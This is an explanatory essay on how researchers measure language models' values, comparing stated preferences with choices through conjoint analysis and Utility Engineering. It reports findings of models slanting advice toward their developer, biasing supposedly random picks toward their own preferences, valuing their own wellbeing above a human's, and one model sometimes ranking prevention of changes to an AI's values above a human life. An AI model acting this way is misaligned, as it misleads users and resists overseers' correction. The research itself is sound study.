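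| | Stated weights | Weights inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred weights had an advantage because the team chose them to fit the decisions. But the stated weights still did poorly, given that guessing among the three possible decisions would be right a third of the time. When asked, the models tended to exaggerate how much more a missed illness counted than a false alarm.

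The inferred weights also changed when the prompt for the decision included the model's own probability estimate, because the model then deferred less. The method assumes that the model bases its decisions on the probabilities it states. A companion study by most of the same team, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), found that decisions reflected some information about the patient that the stated probabilities left out, though little in the strongest models.

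The same method would work for nuclear power. A researcher could ask the model whether to approve a reactor and vary the stated chance of a major accident over the reactor's lifetime. If the model approves the reactor up to a chance of 1 in 10,000 and rejects it above that, it treats the accident as 10,000 times as bad as the reactor's benefits are good. When asked directly how the two compare, it should give a number close to 10,000.

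Advice in ordinary language is harder to score than a diagnosis. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested four models on requests for advice. Each model stated which of ten basic values, such as security and independence, the advice should encourage or discourage, and then wrote the advice. Another model judged which values the advice supported. The match between stated values and advice scored between 0.44 and 0.48, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.3. Reasoning before answering lowered the score for three models and raised it for Gemini 3 Flash.

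Part of this gap may arise because a short reply can't promote ten values. If the model said the advice should encourage a value and then didn't mention it, that counted as a mismatch. The study is better evidence that reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap than of the gap's size.

### Preferences that leak into advice

The post-editing study suggests that a model's preferences can affect work they should have no influence on. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests this with prompts that differ in one detail that shouldn't matter. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when it was another company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Some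 models may have interpreted the question as being about that company's prospects, which would make the difference more reasonable.

A question about jobs rules out that explanation. The user had an interesting job and an offer of a duller one that paid more, and asked only for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about making a dull job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user's current job was there. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in over half of its answers about an Anthropic offer. The other models almost never mentioned one.

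The team's clearest comparison of stated and revealed preference uses leisure activities. Models rated 100 activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, the team showed them two of the activities and asked them to pick one at random for a group of friends. A model that followed the request would pick each equally often. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

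Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of random digits lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which digits stood for which activity. A coin-flipping tool lowered it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these tests, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and because a model without a preference would show no bias.

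Technologies could easily replace the activities. For example, a teacher could ask the model to pick at random whether a class studies nuclear or wind power. If the model keeps picking the one it rates higher, its opinion is affecting a choice the teacher wanted to leave to chance.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their stated preferences. The effects of those preferences on task performance were mixed or absent.

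### Whether the two tasks measure the same thing

In all these comparisons, a mismatch may come from differences between the tasks. In the study by Bo and colleagues, the rating and the bet differed in the information given, the answer format and the question. They acknowledge that this makes direct comparison difficult. They followed the original experiments with people instead of designing matching prompts.

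Researchers can address the objection by varying the information and the question format separately. They could ask for a trust rating after showing the ten predictions, and for a bet without showing them. If the rating and the bet agree whenever the information is the same, then the information caused the mismatch, and if they still disagree, the format caused it.

Noise also makes two measures look less alike than they are. The highest correlation they can be expected to reach is √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. If ratings of technologies have a reliability of 0.8 and budget decisions have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect underlying match would appear as a correlation of about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.41 would then mean an underlying correlation of about 0.65. Repeating each task is enough to estimate both reliabilities.

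The second task might also be unable to detect any preference. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) show how to check for this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, including policies and lives saved in different countries, and ranked the outcomes from those choices. The rankings were coherent enough to predict 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The researchers told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

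Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the outcome the model had ranked high 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, that text won 77% of the time. When the promised outcome was harmful, the text won only 40% of the time against one with no outcome attached. These two results show that the models could change the quality of their writing and that the judges could notice, so the near-even split means that the models' own rankings didn't produce a detectable change in quality.

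A model can choose very consistently between outcomes and still work equally well towards each of them. For example, a model that always picks solar over nuclear power may write equally good grant proposals for both.

The stakes may also be unreal, since a model can't spend the 100 dollars it wins in a bet. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) came closer to real stakes by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models generally preferred technical work over work in real estate, and preferred explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. A similar test for technologies could have a model choose between writing a long report on reactors and one on solar panels, though it might choose the report that is easier to write rather than the one about the technology it favours.

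### When a model should set its opinion aside

Even when two tasks are well matched, a model's choice can differ from its stated opinion without being a mistake. A model that rates nuclear power as better for society than solar power should still help a user who wants solar panels. Whether its choice should follow its opinion depends on the instructions.

| Instruction | Choice follows the stated opinion | Choice doesn't follow it |
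|---|---|---|
| "Use your own judgement." | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| "Follow the user's priorities." | Possible leak | Opinion set aside, as it should be |

The correlation of 0.41 in the editing study belongs in the second row. The users wanted their own opinions preserved, so the ideal correlation was zero. In the budget test for nuclear and solar power, a high correlation would indicate consistency if the prompt left the decision to the model. A study should therefore run the same task twice, once leaving the decision to the model and once telling it to follow the user's priorities. A model that favours nuclear power in the first case and spends according to the user's priorities in the second has an opinion and can put it aside.

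Even under the instruction "Follow the user's priorities", a model may pick what it rates highly because it judges that this is also best for the user. To test this, Betley and colleagues had the models score how good each leisure activity would be for the people involved. The models' own preferences usually explained their picks better than these scores did. For instance, the models seldom picked some controversial activities that scored high on users' welfare but low on preference. But the two scores were so similar overall that the team could not rule out that the models were picking what they judged best for users.

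A researcher could choose cases where the technology a model rates as better for society is not the one that best serves the user's goal. Suppose a user wants the cheapest way to heat a cabin for two more winters, and the model estimates that keeping the old oil stove would cost least. If the model rates heat pumps as better for society and recommends one without mentioning the cost, concern for the user's stated goal can't explain the advice.

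## Working out what the results show about a model's values

Suppose a language model ranks solar power above nuclear power in almost every run, under several wordings, and also gives solar more money when it divides a research budget. Someone might conclude that the model worries more about rare disasters than about land or cost. That argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ranking is stable.
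2. The model's factual estimates don't explain it.
3. The ranking also appears in the model's choices.
4. So the model gives a matching value weight to some effect, such as the risk of a disaster.

The first premise often holds for technologies ranked far apart and fails for those ranked close together. Researchers have studied the second premise least. When they collect a model's verdicts on technologies, they rarely also ask it how many people each one kills or how much carbon it saves, so they can't tell how much of the ranking comes from those estimates. The evidence on the third premise is mixed, since models' preferences affected picks that should have been random but not the quality of their essays.

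Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A developer could train a model to recommend solar power whenever energy comes up. The model's ranking would be stable, would ignore death rates and would affect its budgets. But the model would also recommend solar panels that killed a thousand people a year, because it would be following a rule to choose whatever is called solar power. A value weight implies that enough harm of one kind can cancel a benefit of another, and none of the three premises establishes that the model makes this trade-off.

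### Five explanations for one ranking

At least five explanations fit a preference for solar over nuclear power.

| Explanation | Why the model picks solar | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Common opinion | Most of its training text favours solar | List the effects of both without naming them |
| Factual belief | It overestimates deaths from reactors | State the death rates and ask again |
| Value weight | It counts rare disasters heavily | Vary the stated chance of a disaster |
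| Developer's rule | Post-training taught it to favour solar or avoid endorsing nuclear power | Compare the model before and after post-training |
| Artefact of the question | Solar came first, or the wording favoured it | Swap the order and reword the question |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a model could have learned from newspapers to count disasters heavily, in which case common opinion is the source of the preference and a value weight is how it works now.

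If a model's preference for solar over nuclear disappears when the prompt lists only their effects and not their names, the model may have been repeating what people say about solar, or the name "nuclear" may have led it to consider facts missing from the list, such as construction delays. Adding the delays to the list would distinguish between the two explanations. A quicker way to test whether a developer's rule explains the answer is to use a system prompt that asks for a frank opinion, but that prompt may also influence which opinion the model gives.

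### Conjoint analysis

A single choice reveals little about how much weight a model gives each factor. In the invented scores from the first section, nuclear power had two more points of health benefit than solar and three more points of accident risk. If the model picks solar, that shows only that a point of risk counts more than two thirds as much as a point of health benefit. If it then accepted a reactor with another two points of health benefit, a point of risk would have to count less than four thirds as much, and further choices would narrow the range.

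Conjoint analysis does this systematically. Market researchers developed it to measure how much buyers value each feature of a product. To use it on a language model, a researcher invents technologies and randomly varies their stated effects.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved each year | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| People under surveillance | 5 million | 1 million |

The model picks one technology from each of several hundred such pairs. The researcher then fits a logistic model to the choices:

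ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(L_A − L_B) + β₂(S_A − S_B)

L is the number of lives saved, in thousands, and S is the number of people under surveillance, in millions. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each score replaced by a weighted sum of the stated effects.

Suppose the fit gives β₁ = 0.8 and β₂ = −0.2. Technology A then scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, and B scores 0.6, so the model should pick A 69% of the time. The ratio of the coefficients, 0.8/0.2 = 4, is the exchange rate, which means that saving a thousand lives offsets the surveillance of four million people. A saves two thousand more lives than B, so the model would pick each technology half the time if A kept eight million more people under surveillance than B, or nine million in total.

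The ratio is more informative than either coefficient, because the coefficients also reflect how consistently the model answers. A model with coefficients of 0.4 and −0.1 makes the same trade-off but picks A only 60% of the time. If the standard errors of the original coefficients are 0.08 and 0.04 and the errors are independent, the ratio's relative standard error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 22%, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 5.8 million people.

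The prompt states the effects, so the model doesn't need to estimate them, and its beliefs about real technologies have much less influence. Varying the stated risks and benefits randomly also keeps them nearly uncorrelated, which makes it easier to separate the weight the model gives to each than with real technologies.

The researcher can return to real technologies and ask the model for its estimates in separate conversations. Suppose it estimates that an AI system for cancer screening would save 2,000 lives and monitor 3 million people, and that a vaccination register would save 3,000 lives and monitor 1 million. The weights above give scores of 1.0 and 2.2, so the model should prefer the register 77% of the time. If it usually prefers the AI system, either the researcher left out an effect that matters to the choice, or the model favours the AI label itself.

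To measure the label's influence, the researcher can randomly label half of the invented technologies "AI system". If the label adds 0.4 to a technology's score, it counts as much as 500 lives a year. That would be a pro-AI bias, unless the model is using the label to infer effects that the prompt doesn't mention.

The formula assumes that effects add up, which would be wrong for a model that rejects any technology with more than a certain amount of surveillance. Fitting low and high levels of surveillance separately would reveal such a limit. Published conjoint studies in which language models judge technologies are hard to find. In closely related work, Yamin and colleagues use medical cases to infer trade-offs from choices, though the choices are between actions with uncertain outcomes.

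### Utility Engineering

The best-known attempt to find values in a model's choices is *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They sampled about 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs and asked about each one 20 times, ten times in each order. They then fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry model:

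P(x beats y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, meaning how much the model favours it, and σ is how much that utility varies between answers. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

The team tested the utilities on pairs it had left out of the fitting, and GPT-4o's predicted the preferred outcome in 92% of them, compared with about 50% for random answers. Accuracy was higher for models that scored better on a general knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76), and circular triads fell below 1% in the largest models. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which the team attributes to overlapping training text.

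Some of this coherence is easy to achieve because of the outcomes on the list. They include an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth and a gift of ten dollars, which almost any competent model would rank in the same order. Similarly, a list of vaccines and nuclear weapons would produce more coherence than a list of solar panels and wind turbines.

The exchange rates attracted more attention than the coherence. For each country, the team fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

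U(N) = a · ln N + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same height. GPT-4o valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. The team also reports that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and notes that a model may deny such rankings when asked directly.

A large exchange rate can come from a modest preference. Suppose both countries have a slope a of 0.4 and Japan's curve is 0.92 higher. The exchange rate is then exp(0.92/0.4), or about 10 American lives per Japanese life. But if every σ is 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 74% of the time. The rate is high because saving ten times as many people adds little utility, so it reflects the model's insensitivity to numbers as well as its preference between countries.

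Two further results suggest that the utilities are more than a summary of forced choices. In larger models, the team could predict the utilities from the numbers inside the network as the model read an outcome, although a model that only represented how people would rank the outcomes could produce the same result. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

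### Critics and replies

Some criticism concerns what the question means. The prompt asks which "state of the world" the model would prefer but doesn't say that the people in the other option will die, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the more welcome one. The forum post introducing Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a follow-up that applied a similar method, points to critics of the original study. When one critic reran part of the experiment with prompts that spelled out who would die under each option, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

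Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model compares an outcome with its own assumptions about the present, so a model that assumed cancer had already been cured would give little utility to news of a cure. Questions about technologies have the same problem if they don't specify a baseline.

*Randomness, Not Representation* casts more doubt on whether such preferences belong to the model, since GPT-4o's hierarchy of countries depended on the answer scale. It also questions whether a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Likewise, a model that shares environmentalists' views on nuclear power may not share their views on genetically modified crops.

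In the most thorough test of stability, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any task. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average, 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rankings of world events such as nuclear war changed least, while those of outcomes about animals and human lives changed more.

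The trade-offs were less stable than the ranking. Trhlik and colleagues measured each trade-off by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but for none of them in the news, Reddit and no-task contexts.

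The factor of 2.47 probably overstates the typical change. It compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ somewhat by chance alone. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. The 2.47 figure is also a ratio of utilities, so it doesn't translate directly into numbers of lives. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to want. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects.

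Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with numerical judgements in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. This is only indirect evidence about the models' own values, because they were judging someone else's preferences.

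Defenders of the method reply that order effects can reflect indifference. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000, whichever came first, but it chose consistently when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Across many models, averaging the two orders made the utilities better at predicting choices that weren't used to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues also placed the questions after long records of programming work, and the utilities barely changed. This is compatible with the results of Trhlik and colleagues, because a writing task might give a model a reason to choose differently, while programming records don't.

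Zhou and Ackerman also found this coherence in newer models, where even the worst fit predicted 89% of held-back choices. So the evidence supports the broad ranking of very different outcomes much better than it supports any particular exchange rate. A conjoint study of technologies would need to repeat its choices in several contexts before reporting that a thousand lives equal the surveillance of four million people.

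Bush and colleagues raise a different objection, that the stances models express are statistical patterns from training data and not genuine perspectives. For example, they suggest that LLaMA gave AI perfect scores for clean energy because its training data contained too much techno-optimistic text. This is hard to check because Meta hasn't published the data.

Mazeika and colleagues also trace models' preferences to training text, so the disagreement is mainly about what that origin implies. People get many of their values from what they hear and read, and those values still guide their decisions. One test is to have a model judge invented technologies that no text discusses. Its preferences should become erratic if it only repeats familiar opinions. If it still trades lives against privacy in a regular way, it has something that works like a value weight. Choices alone can't show whether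 the model cares about lives or privacy.

### From choices between items to a ranking of values

A researcher can also rank a model's values directly by asking it questions that set one value against another. The forum study *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, by a researcher named Tim, uses 43,960 such questions from an earlier dataset. One sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing" by having a volunteer on a police investigation ask how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive.

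Grading software scores how strongly the model's reply expresses each value, and the value with the higher score wins the contest. A Bradley–Terry fit uses the results to rank 3,302 values. The fit correctly predicted 88% of held-back contests for Grok-4 and 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62% for o4-mini. Guessing would get 50%, so the ranking for o4-mini is much less informative than the other two.

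The scores show how strong a preference is. Grok-4 scored "dramatic craft" 7.1 points above "narrative restraint", which means "dramatic craft" should win 99.9% of their contests. GPT-4.1-mini's gap of 1.7 points implies a win rate of about 85%.

A win for one value over another doesn't always show that the model weighed the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to explain how to recover the files and recommended leaving the work to experts. Its reply scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice won. But a rule against giving such instructions could have produced the same result.

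Another of Tim's experiments supports the same conclusion. The rankings predicted better than chance which values four models would express in longer conversations, although that test covered only 20 pairs of values. But when Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's top-ranked values, the model was generally no less likely to refuse. Tim suggests that training may have created something like hard rules that override other values.

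Claude's and Grok's value rankings were negatively correlated, which seems to conflict with the finding that capable models have similar utilities. The results probably differ because they come from different lists of items. Almost every model prefers a cure for a disease to a debt, while the choice between drama and restraint can vary more with each developer's style. Similarly, models are more likely to disagree about technologies when a question sets privacy against safety, such as whether a hospital should install cameras, than when it compares vaccines with nuclear weapons.

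### Developers' rules about opinions

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under it, Claude should by default give balanced information on political and social topics, present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions. Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults.

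The rule about unrequested opinions doesn't forbid answering "Is nuclear power good for society?", because the user has requested an opinion. Askell and colleagues also criticise responses that hedge everything. But they compare Claude with professionals who deal with the public, most of whom would avoid taking sides on a divisive issue.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a similar role for ChatGPT. Its 2025 versions told models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant views on questions with several sides. They also referred to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

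Such rules affect some technologies more than others. A model that follows them can say plainly that vaccines have done more good than harm, because the evidence strongly supports this, but will tend to hedge about nuclear power, which divides political parties in many countries. In a paired choice that doesn't allow hedging, the model might split its answers evenly whenever a contested technology appears. The Bradley–Terry formula would then place every contested technology near the middle of the ranking. Readers could think the model had judged nuclear power to be moderately beneficial, when it had only followed a rule about controversial topics.

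A developer's document can also suggest a particular verdict of a technology. Askell and colleagues write that AI may be one of the most world-changing and dangerous inventions in history, and they also expect enormous benefits from it. They describe Anthropic's decision to build AI anyway as a bet that it is better for companies focused on safety to be at the frontier. A Claude model that describes AI as both very promising and very dangerous may therefore be repeating its developer's position, but its answer could also come from the evidence or from other training text. To find out, Anthropic could train two copies of a model, one with those passages and one without, and compare their verdicts of AI.

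### Whether models should give verdicts

Anthropic says a model fails to respect users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side of a political issue or refuses to engage with some arguments. The same reasoning applies to contested technologies, especially when one model talks to millions of people. A newspaper columnist also takes sides, but readers can see whose opinion it is and compare it with others. In the British guide to decision analysis from the first section, the preferences come from the people with a stake in the decision, whereas a model that announces a winner uses its own. Restraint also makes sense because close rankings are unstable, and a confident answer about solar and wind power might reverse in another context.

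An answer that gives no verdict can still favor one side, because the model chooses which benefits and harms to list. Users can challenge an open verdict more easily than a selection of facts. Balance can also mislead, as it would if a model gave equal weight to the arguments for and against vaccines. Someone about to vote in a referendum on nuclear power may have read enough lists of arguments and want to know which side they favor.

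How firm a verdict a model should give depends on how much value weights affect the answer. If almost any reasonable weights favour vaccines, a plain verdict imposes very little on the user. Plausible weights can favour either nuclear or solar power, so there the model would do better to state its estimates and the point at which the answer changes. With the invented scores from the first section, it could say that solar is better unless accident risk counts less than two thirds as much as health. Users could then apply their own weights. The model would still have chosen which effects to compare, so a user who cares most about land or nuclear waste would need to ask the model to include them.
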